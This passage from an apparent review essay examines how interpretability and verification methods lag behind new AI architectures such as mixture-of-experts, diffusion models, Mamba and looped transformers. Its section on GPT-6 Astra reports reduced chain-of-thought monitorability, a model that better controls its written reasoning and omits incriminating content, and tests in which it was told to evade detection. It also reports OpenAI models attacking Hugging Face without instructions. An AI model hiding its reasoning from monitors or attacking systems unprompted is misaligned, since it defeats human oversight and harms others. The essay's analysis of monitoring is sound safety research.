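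Rerouting also makes it harder to find out what a layer does. In activation patching, a standard test, researchers copy an internal vector from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that a patch in an MoE layer may change which experts run later. If it does, both the copied vector and the new experts affect the output, and the test can't separate their effects. Researchers could hold the later experts fixed, but the model would then run a combination of experts that normal routing might never produce.

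### What a single expert does

Researchers have tried to interpret the choice of experts since the early sparse language models. The paper that introduced Mixtral counted which experts handled which subjects and found no obvious pattern by topic. That analysis came out with the model, so in that sense there was no lag. More detailed work appeared in 2026, with conflicting findings about how much a single expert does.

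Herbst and colleagues compared experts with ordinary feed-forward layers in 12 models, using 58 concepts that included parts of speech, LaTeX commands and features of computer code. For each concept, they picked the $k$ neurons (single numbers inside a layer or expert) whose average activity differed most between texts with and without it, then trained a classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough, the model has something close to a dedicated detector for that concept.

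Single neurons in experts often scored close to perfect, much better than single neurons in ordinary layers. The difference shrank as $k$ grew. Neurons were cleaner in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Qwen, which runs 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which runs 25%. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token, also beat an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size is unlikely to explain the result.

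The comparison still favours the experts somewhat. Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best one. In the Qwen model they chose from 6,144 experts, while an ordinary model has only one feed-forward network per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that its router had sent to it, so those tokens were already partly sorted.

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. A language model read the 20 passages to which an expert made its largest contributions and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to pick out other passages where the expert was active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which is high only when the model finds most of the right passages and selects few wrong ones. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another handles the names of Iranian provinces and districts, and a third completes the rules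 of role-playing games. The researchers conclude that experts carry out narrow tasks rather than covering broad subjects such as biology.

A further test used sentences written to trigger particular experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", a suitable expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the labelled expert was one of the eight largest contributors to the expected word. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The control sentences are better evidence, since the router did not choose the expert in 80% of them. Switching the expert off and checking whether the model still predicted "room" would be a stronger test.

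In *RouterInterp* (October 2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argued almost the opposite, that a typical expert handles many unrelated things. One expert they studied responds both to C++ preprocessor commands and to herbs and spices. They suggested two reasons. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also rewards routers for spreading work evenly, so if a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to divide each topic among many experts.

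For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. All 20 should fall into one group if the expert had one coherent subject, while random features would occupy about 16.6 groups. On average, the features occupied 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 for OLMoE.

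These numbers are strong evidence against each expert having only one subject, but they don't rule out a main subject, because counting groups doesn't distinguish experts that have one from those that don't. For example, an expert with ten features about Java and ten on scattered subjects could occupy 11 groups, and so could an expert with no main subject.

Lasy and colleagues also built a labelling method that shows a language model examples of up to 45 features for each expert. They compared its labels with labels from Herbst and colleagues' method:

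| Model | RouterInterp | Herbst and colleagues' method | List of common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.492 | 0.383 | 0.299 |
| OLMoE | 0.602 | 0.305 | 0.342 |

These F1 scores are much lower than the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but the two tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so a scorer that marked every passage positive would get 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive passages and 85 negative ones, where the same scorer would get 0.26. More importantly, Herbst and colleagues chose passages where the expert contributed most, whereas Lasy and colleagues used any passage that the router sent to the expert, and a label can describe an expert's strongest responses very well but miss most of the occasions when it runs.

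The cleaner neurons don't contradict RouterInterp either, because an expert has hundreds of neurons and could have one for brackets and another for spices. The disagreement is over whether the expert as a whole has a role that one sentence can describe.

A third study measured what experts contribute, instead of how often they run. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on the combined output of the experts in three layers of the Qwen model. Before its ReLU, an SAE feature is a weighted sum of that output, which is itself a weighted sum over experts, so the feature's activity divides exactly:

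$$f_i=\sum_j g_j\,(w_i\cdot u_j)+b_i$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its weight from the router, and $w_i$ is the direction that the feature detects. If two experts each have a weight of 0.5 and their outputs score 6 and 2 in that direction, they contribute 3 and 1, or 75% and 25% of the total.

In layer 30, the largest contribution from one expert to an active feature averaged 51% of the total, and the smallest averaged 0.5%. The router's weights were much more even, from 23% down to 7%. About 62% of the features had exactly one expert with a large share, which Zhuo and colleagues define as at least 20%. In a language model's descriptions of these features, most experts had a few main themes. One dealt mainly with Java and another with web pages.

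This may explain much of the disagreement. A router must choose eight experts for every token, even if only one or two contribute much. An expert can therefore run on many kinds of text but matter for only a few, so RouterInterp would find a wide range of subjects and Zhuo and colleagues a narrow one. The studies also used different models, and a summary of an expert's main themes leaves out the rare ones. Removing the "Java expert" may therefore affect more than Java.

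### Diffusion models for images

Attention maps were again quick to arrive. Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022, and by October Tang and colleagues had published DAAM, which adds up the attention between each word of a prompt and each part of the picture to produce a heat map for every word. The objection to attention maps for text also applies here, since a strong connection between a word and a region doesn't prove that the word caused what appears there.

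In October 2024, Surkov and colleagues trained some of the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for image generators, using SDXL Turbo, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion. This was 26 months after Stable Diffusion's release, but only 13 months after the first SAEs for language models.

In May 2025, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues moved on to FLUX.1, a leading image generator with 12 billion parameters, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. With the usual recipe, more than 99% of the SAE's features never became active, even though FLUX.1 is itself a transformer with a residual stream.

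Many features were inactive because a few dozen directions accounted for most of the variation in the stream. If one number in a vector typically varies by 100 and another by 1, ignoring the second adds only about 1 to the squared error, while ignoring the first adds about 10,000. The SAE therefore uses its features to reconstruct the large directions. Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that every direction varied by the same amount, and the share of inactive features fell below 30%.

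They could then steer pictures by adding a feature to part of the image, but only if the prompt already suggested something similar. A feature for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Steering at every denoising step also damaged the picture, so they steered during only the first five of seven steps. Most of the SAEs came from a version of FLUX.1 that can finish a picture in one step, so this work provides little evidence about how features develop over a long denoising process.

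### Diffusion models for text

LLaDA, an early diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, appeared in February 2025. A year later, *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented the first set of SAEs for such models, covering LLaDA and the 7-billion-parameter Dream. For comparison, the researchers also trained matching SAEs on two ordinary transformers, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Wang and colleagues needed no new equations for the SAE, but they had to make two decisions because of the denoising loop. The first was how to handle masked positions, where the vectors represent guesses rather than the real tokens an SAE learns from in an ordinary language model. They trained separate SAEs on masked and unmasked positions. The second was when and where to steer, because the model revises the whole text many times. They added the feature at each of 30 steps, at every position in Dream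 and only at the masked positions in LLaDA.

A common way to test an SAE is to replace the model's internal vector with the SAE's copy and measure how much worse the predictions become. In some early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the predictions improved. A perfect copy would leave them unchanged, so the improvement shows that the SAE is doing something different from the original model. Wang and colleagues present the improvement as a strength, and perhaps the SAE does remove noise.

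For steering, they scored how much more strongly the text expressed the intended concept and added 0.3 times the change in fluency. Each model was most steerable at a different depth:

| Layer | Qwen | Best SAE for Dream |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Wang and colleagues report that steering works 2 to 10 times as well in the deep layers of diffusion models. Comparing each model at its best layer gives a ratio of about 2.5. Dream is a good model to compare with Qwen because its developers started from Qwen's weights. This also makes it a weaker test of whether SAEs work on diffusion models in general. LLaDA is better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch.

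In an ordinary language model, the vectors at a position stay the same once computed, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. In a diffusion model, a word's internal features may keep changing through the loop even after the model has chosen the word, because later tokens can affect it. Researchers therefore have to specify the step when they describe what a position represents.

Wang and colleagues tracked these changes in Dream's features while it solved 800 school maths problems. Dream got 8% right when it filled in positions in random order, and 56% or 59%, depending on the measure of confidence, when it filled in the most confident positions first. In the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed a lot at first and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the words were fixed. Both kinds of change were smaller in the random order.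 These patterns might help people choose a good order, but a comparison of three orders can't show that the feature changes caused the better answers.

An SAE trained on the base version of Dream also worked on the version trained to follow instructions, except in the deepest layer tested. Reusing SAEs this way could save money, because developers often release several versions of one model and would otherwise have to train a separate SAE for each layer of each version.

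### What transfers beyond transformers

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens, knowledge editing and some circuit analysis to Mamba, RWKV or models that combine images and text, "with varying success". They also cite early theoretical work suggesting that some findings about transformers reflect more general properties of neural networks. But most of the tools they survey were developed around the residual stream, attention and feed-forward layers of transformers that generate one token at a time.

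They consider the main questions about state-space models still open. Nobody has a general account of how a recurrent state stores information, whether it packs several concepts into the same numbers, or how to trace a cause through hundreds of updates. Paulo and colleagues' quick success doesn't answer these questions, because most of their tools read the stream between blocks and they tested no circuit methods.

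Many studies of ordinary language models try to explain the choice of next token, such as whether the model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion language model may fill in several positions at once and has no single next token, so researchers must first decide what to measure. According to the survey, the number of possible routes through a mixture of experts also greatly enlarges the search for a circuit. Choosing 8 of 128 experts allows more than a trillion combinations in one layer alone.

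Researchers have not fully applied the newer tools to older architectures either. Circuit analysis began with CNNs, but Barez and colleagues report that large-scale studies of feature extraction and circuits in modern CNNs are still scarce. No technical feature of CNNs obviously prevents such work, so the more likely reason is that most interpretability researchers now study language models.

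## A reported case: recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers run automated monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors need no access to the network's internals, but they rely on a limit of ordinary transformers, which can do only so much computation before they have to produce a token. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had loosened this limit in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released two days later.

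### Why a transformer has to write things down

Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have computed, even when attention reads earlier positions in the text. A network with 36 layers can therefore carry out at most 36 steps in sequence before it produces a token, however long the prompt is. The token then enters the first layer as input, and the computation continues. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that information has no other way to get from a later layer back to an earlier one, so any long enough chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the text.

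Suppose a problem takes 90 operations, each of which needs the previous result, and the network uses four layers for each operation. With 36 layers it can do nine operations per token, so it has to write at least nine intermediate results before the answer, and a monitor can read them.

Recurrent depth lets a network do more before each token by running some of its layers several times. If $p$ layers come before the loop, $k$ layers are inside it, $c$ layers come after it, and the network goes round $r$ times, the depth is

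$$D=p+rk+c$$

A network with two layers before the loop, four inside and two after has the weights of only eight layers, but it can be as deep as its designers like:

| Passes through the loop | Depth | Intermediate results it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 9 |
| 17 | 72 | 4 |
| 89 | 360 | 0 |

Real networks don't divide their work this neatly. With better training, the 36-layer network might also need only two layers per operation, and then it too could need only four intermediate results. Written reasoning can therefore shrink without any change in architecture, which makes it hard to tell what happened in Astra.

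Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues tested looping on addition, maths problems and other reasoning tasks in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (February 2025). A transformer with $k$ layers run $L$ times did nearly as well as an ordinary one with $kL$ layers, and much better than one with $k$ layers. They also proved that a looped model can simulate $T$ steps of written reasoning with $T$ loops. Looping saves weights but not arithmetic, since four layers run eight times take as much arithmetic as 32 separate layers. If looping also makes a model cheaper to run, as press reports about Astra suggest, it must be because a smaller model is good enough or because the model writes fewer tokens.

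Coconut, a research model that Hao and colleagues published in December 2024, removes the text more directly. It feeds the network's last internal vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A model like this can reason indefinitely without writing anything, which a model with a fixed number of loops can't do. Researchers call both designs latent reasoning. Critics often use the word "neuralese" for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

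### The 2025 position paper

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their position paper in July 2025. They argued that monitoring can work because models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and tend to do so even on easier ones. They acknowledged that monitoring could still fail, since some harmful actions may take little reasoning, and a model could write harmless text while the harmful part of its reasoning stays in its internal vectors.

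In a short passage on new architectures, the paper cites Coconut and the recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues published in February 2025, and warns that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Korbak and colleagues asked researchers to measure how much these designs reduce readability and whether a hybrid could preserve some readability. They also suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor. A developer that released such a model would explain the decision in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

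### Reports and replies in September 2026

*The Information* got its account of Astra from an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the position paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

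Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports a practical reason for the alarm. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read any of the reasoning.

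Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-author of the position paper, replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do little in one step. The invented example supports this inference, since doubling the depth from 36 to 72 only reduced the intermediate results from nine to four.

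However, OpenAI measured Astra's decline in monitorability against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than GPT-4, and Pachocki's figure doesn't show how deep Sol is. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked Pachocki's figure.

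OpenAI has not plainly confirmed that Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny it. Kahn treats it as fact, reporting that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. That is close to a confirmation, but it is a journalist's summary of social media posts. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives none.

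OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor. Its system card describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also says Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. The most worrying results come largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

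By publishing these results, OpenAI did much of what the position paper had asked for. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office. It is debatable whether OpenAI should also have explained its choice of architecture. The position paper suggested this for models without monitorable reasoning, and OpenAI maintains that Astra's reasoning can still be useful to a monitor.

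### Whether the loop caused the decline

In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), Pachocki had already given three reasons "not contingent on architecture changes" why monitoring was becoming harder. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) makes models more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning.

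That last reason is hard to separate from architecture. If a loop helps a model learn more from the same pretraining, the improvement in pretraining is partly an effect of the loop.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether it has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Raschka sees no evidence that looping made Astra harder to monitor. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs shorter notes. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese edition of the article, GPT-5.6 Luna, from the previous generation, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

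Shorter notes probably explain part of the decline, but they can't explain all of it. According to the system card, as quoted by The Stack, Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths", even for monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning. So the difference mostly remains when the two models write about the same amount. The loop may not be responsible, since a model that is better at controlling its chain of thought could produce the same result.

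The best evidence on causes is from November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines how the stages of development affect two abilities. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved when the pretrained model predicted text better and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and text generated by other models can increase the ability to control the chain of thought on request. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale up.

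Architecture can therefore contribute to the problem, though it is only one of several causes. To measure how much it contributes in Astra, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the loop, with the same data and amount of computation, and compare the two. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison.

The decline continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI published the new model's system card on 17 November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) lists its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. OpenAI does not appear to have published the architecture of either model, so the further decline doesn't help identify the cause.

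### Reading the loop directly

If a model reasons in its internal vectors, researchers could try to read them. In July 2025, Lu, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* on Huginn-3.5B, the recurrent-depth model from Geiping and colleagues. They converted the vectors inside the loop into scores for possible tokens, as the logit lens does, and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results of a calculation ranked. For $(2+3)\times 4$, for instance, a readable chain of thought would show "5" rising to the top in an early pass and "20" in a later one.

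Lu and colleagues found little evidence of such a pattern. Their results depended heavily on which layer they looked at and how they decoded it, and were inconsistent from one block of the loop to the next. Paulo and colleagues had found Mamba much easier to read with the tuned lens.

When a lens fails to reveal a chain of reasoning, the lens may be unsuitable or the chain may not exist. Huginn may have had little such reasoning to find, since running its loop more times brought only marginal gains and left it far behind models that write out their reasoning. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that developers have less incentive to replace written reasoning with loops. But the evidence comes from one small model in 2025, and a company with far more computing power could get better results.

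*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (April 2026) is more encouraging for interpretability. In many looped models, the vector after each block settles towards a fixed point, a value that another pass through the loop leaves unchanged. For example, if each pass halves a number and adds 3, a number that starts at 0 goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. Each block has its own fixed point, so the vector eventually follows the same cycle on every pass. Within each pass, the layers often go through stages similar to those of an ordinary transformer.

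This suggests that a tool fitted to one late pass might work on the other late passes, so researchers wouldn't need a new one for each. It would help less with the early passes, where the vector is still changing and most of the useful computation may happen. Models that never settle would be harder still. In a controlled experiment in the same paper, stable models behaved more predictably when they ran for extra passes.

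Most of the other work dates from 2026. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), an August study of a recurrent-depth model, cites an April paper by Dilgren and Wiegreffe on whether latent reasoning models are easy to interpret. It also cites a June paper by Sharma and Vu on blind spots in the readout, the step that turns an internal vector into token scores, and a July paper by Popescu and colleagues on how looped models determine when to stop. In September, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied how looped models handle longer problems than those in their training, and in October, *Inside the Loop* (2026) analyzed one artificial task.

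### Twenty-one months

| Date | Event | Months before Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Coconut | 21 |
| February 2025 | Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model | 19 |
| July 2025 | Lu and colleagues' attempt to read that model; the position paper | 14 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's first set of monitorability tests | 9 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's study of whether models can control their written reasoning | 6 |
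| April 2026 | *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*; OpenAI releases test data and code | 5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0 |

The first attempt to interpret Geiping and colleagues' model came five months after the model itself, a shorter lag than any of the interpretability lags for CNNs or ordinary transformers. But looped transformers are older than that model. Raschka begins their history with the Universal Transformer of 2018, and counting from then makes the lag about seven years. Either way, the first attempt came more than a year before a leading model reportedly used the design, so interpretability researchers started unusually early.

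They used it mostly to study small models and artificial tasks. OpenAI concentrated on measuring how well written reasoning can be monitored, beginning with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", and found that the models struggled to control it. A month later, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could run the same measurements.

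The tests allowed OpenAI to detect and report Astra's decline on the day of release, whatever its cause. But they measure how much a monitor can learn from the text and don't recover information missing from it. No published method appears to recover this information reliably for a looped model of any size, so there has been a first adaptation to recurrent depth but apparently no working one. Outside researchers can experiment on open looped models such as Huginn and ByteDance's Ouro, but not on Astra, because OpenAI has released neither its weights nor a description of its architecture.

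## What causes the lag

Outside researchers can't adapt interpretability tools to GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI keeps its weights private. But Mamba's weights have been public since its release in December 2023, and the first verifier for Mamba-type models still took 35 months, so secrecy can't be the only cause of long lags. There are at least five others:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
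|---|---|---|
| A method's mathematics covers only certain operations | Methods that use parts common to both architectures transfer at once, and others fail at particular components | Long lags where the existing mathematics is enough |
| Researchers wait until an architecture has clearly won | Most adaptations come after the architecture becomes dominant | Early work on architectures that haven't won |
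| Outsiders lack the weights or don't know the design | Work starts soon after a strong open model appears | Long lags on open models |
| Software supports only the old architecture | Work increases when libraries add support | Early work without support, or no increase afterwards |
| Safety methods have few people and little money | Lags depend on whether a few individuals take an interest | Equally long lags in large, well-funded fields |
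| Large models cost too much to study | First adaptations on small models come quickly, and working ones much later | Long lags even on small models |

More than one cause can affect the same case, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Mathematics that covers only some operations

Steering and the tuned lens worked on Mamba without changes because they use the residual stream. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave misleading explanations until Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote new rules for some of Mamba's components. Researchers tried all these methods on Mamba within months of its release, so differences between the methods probably explain why only one needed new rules.

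Two recent studies tested whether findings about one architecture also hold for another. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with Pythia, an ordinary transformer. Nearly all of Mamba's features had a counterpart in Pythia, except some related to document structure and formatting. The paper concludes that circuit analysis and steering should transfer well.

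The comparison made matches easier to find than it should have. It matched each Mamba feature to the most similar of 32,768 Pythia features, but the Mamba autoencoder had only 12,288 features. If each candidate had a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching by luck, the chance of at least one such match would be 46% with 12,288 candidates and 81% with 32,768. Similar features also don't guarantee that a tool will work. Relevance propagation failed because of the operations Mamba uses, and it would have failed even if every feature had a perfect match.

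Small changes within transformers can also make existing methods less effective. Each attention layer contains several parallel units called heads, and many newer models save memory by letting groups of heads share their keys and values. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how often interfering with a single head changed a model's answer. For the most influential head, the rate was 43% to 63% in models with ordinary attention but 20% in models with shared keys and values. A method that searches for one decisive head will still run on the newer models, but it will probably find less.

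### Waiting for a winner

Adapting a method to an architecture that nobody ends up using is mostly wasted work, so it makes sense to wait. The early history of CNNs fits this explanation, as people did little safety work on them while the rest of the field ignored them.

Mamba is an exception, because some interpretability researchers studied it when its success was possible but not certain. In 2024, Danielle and Paulo's *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works* explained the architecture to other interpretability researchers and gave reasons for studying it. Mamba's performance had improved with size about as well as that of transformers like Llama, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The memory it needs for earlier text stays constant however long the text is. AI21 had also just built Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and a transformer that scored about as well as Mixtral.

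Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had a reason to study Mamba that didn't depend on its success. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (2024), a paper from the same project, they wanted to know how well today's interpretability techniques will work on future models, and Mamba was a convenient test. They studied sentences such as "Emma and Shelby had fun at school. Shelby gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Emma". Using circuit-analysis tools developed before Mamba, they found that much of the computation for this task passes through layer 39, which shifts each name one position forward and stores it in the recurrent state.

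Waiting for an architecture to be adopted may explain the later work better than it explains the first adaptations. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a 2026 conference paper, still calls the interpretability of state-space models "relatively underexplored", though researchers often say this about their own topic. Another 2026 project, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, adapts a relative of the sparse autoencoder to Mamba. The stated reason is that a growing number of leading models mix Mamba layers with attention.

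### Access to weights and designs

Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text but not the internal numbers that produced it, as *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out. Without those numbers, outsiders can still estimate uncertainty by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, but they can't train a sparse autoencoder or prove anything about the network.

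We can use Mixtral's release to look at what open weights change. Willison (2024) notes in *9th January 2024* that the Mixtral paper came out exactly a month after the model, which dates the weights to early December 2023. The developers called it the strongest model with open weights at the time, in an announcement quoted on Hugging Face's *Mixtral* page. Of the six papers that Herbst and colleagues cite on whether experts specialize in subjects or in particular tokens, one dates from 2021 and five from 2024 or later. We would expect this pattern if access mattered, but six citations are weak evidence of a trend, especially since researchers tend to cite recent work.

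Open weights don't guarantee a short lag. Wang and colleagues' certification method for MoE language models came almost three years after the open-weight model Mixtral. Researchers also don't always need open weights, because they can train small models of their own, as Shi and colleagues did for the first transformer verifier.

If a developer keeps a model's architecture secret, outsiders don't know which operations it uses and can't tell which of their methods need new rules. The developer's own staff may adapt methods without publishing them, which would make the lag look longer in the public record than it was inside the company.

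### Software built for the old architecture

TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and changing a language model's internal numbers. Its early versions contained one general transformer, and contributors had to convert each new model to fit it. Once a model was converted, experiments written for other models worked on it too. Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models "lagged behind the field".

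Mixtral and Mamba appeared within days of each other, so their dates are easy to compare:

| | Mixtral (mixture of experts) | Mamba (state-space model) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Early December 2023 | 1 December 2023 |
| TransformerLens | 28 April 2024 | 17 April 2026, preliminary |
| NNsight | By July 2024, as it accepts any PyTorch model | By July 2024, for the same reason |

The TransformerLens date for Mixtral comes from two package sites. The change log copied on Safety's *Transformer-lens* page lists Mixtral under version 1.16.0, and piwheels' *transformer-lens* page gives that version's release date.

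Mixtral reached TransformerLens in less than five months because it is an ordinary transformer except for its expert layers. Some of the delay may have come from a backlog of contributions. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes taking over as part-time maintainer at the start of April 2024, when many contributions had been waiting a long time for a reply. About 30 went into the library that month, including the one that added Mixtral.

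The converted Mixtral also doesn't behave exactly like the original. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page warns that a small rounding error can make the router choose a different expert, which changes the output much more than the rounding error alone would. This makes it harder to check whether a conversion is correct.

Mamba has no attention, so it did not fit the general transformer. Danielle and Paulo released a separate tool, which PyPI's *Mamba Lens* page describes as a port of TransformerLens with all the same functions. TransformerLens itself took more than 28 months to add Mamba, and Larson calls the result a rough proof of concept. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Mamba* page says that the company's widely used library for running models, Transformers, added Mamba on 5 March 2024, three months after Mamba's release.

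TransformerLens could finally add Mamba because version 3.0 runs a model's original code instead of converting the model. A short adapter records which part of the model does what. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families in 2024.

NNsight had avoided the problem from the start because it attaches to any model written in PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks. For example, a researcher can use it to set the output of layer 5 to zero, whatever that layer computes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that by July 2024 a group that included some of NNsight's developers had used it to study how Mamba recalls facts.

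The lack of support in TransformerLens didn't prevent early work on Mamba. Paulo and colleagues published their tests four months after Mamba's release, two years before the library supported it. The lack of support may have discouraged people who didn't want to build their own tools. But NNsight was available from 2024, and the field still looked underexplored in 2026, which suggests that software was not the main obstacle. Neither library would have helped with verification, because they let researchers read a number inside Mamba but not prove what range it must stay in.

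### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep CNNs by 1989, but the processors of the time were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the networks' computation. Graphics chips, designed for games and animation, were much better at them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

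Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker's argument helps explain the longest lags in this history, such as the 29 years between the postcode reader and the first verifiers for CNNs. Hardware held back CNNs for most of that time, so there were few in use that needed checking.

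The argument applies less well to the safety methods. Hooker's main concern is the money and time needed to depart from the usual approach. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, but a few researchers built an interpretability tool for Mamba within months. Safety methods also tend to run on the same chips and software as the models they are applied to, so hardware that suits a new architecture often suits the methods too.

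Some methods may suit the available hardware better than others. Hooker describes how capsule networks, a 2017 alternative to CNNs, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips because they rely on unusual operations. Exact verifiers such as Reluplex could also be slow on graphics chips, since they work through many separate cases. Linear relaxation consists largely of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly, and this may have helped it become the more popular approach.

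Specialized hardware could even shorten adaptation lags by keeping the same architecture dominant for longer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers may lead developers to neglect text diffusion. That would be bad for research on new designs but would give safety researchers fewer designs to catch up with. Work on text diffusion has not stopped entirely, since the diffusion language model LLaDA appeared two months before the paper.

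Hooker acknowledges that the theory is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different hardware. Similarly, we can't know how many people would have studied Mamba if TransformerLens had supported it in 2024.

### People and money

Recent counts of the people and money behind these three kinds of method are hard to find. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed more than any other subfield to the growth in safety papers up to 2019, but they had no reliable count for verification. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) called mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of what networks compute internally, "a small field" that was growing quickly. The explanation depends on how the number of safety researchers compares with the number of people developing new models, and neither source makes that comparison.

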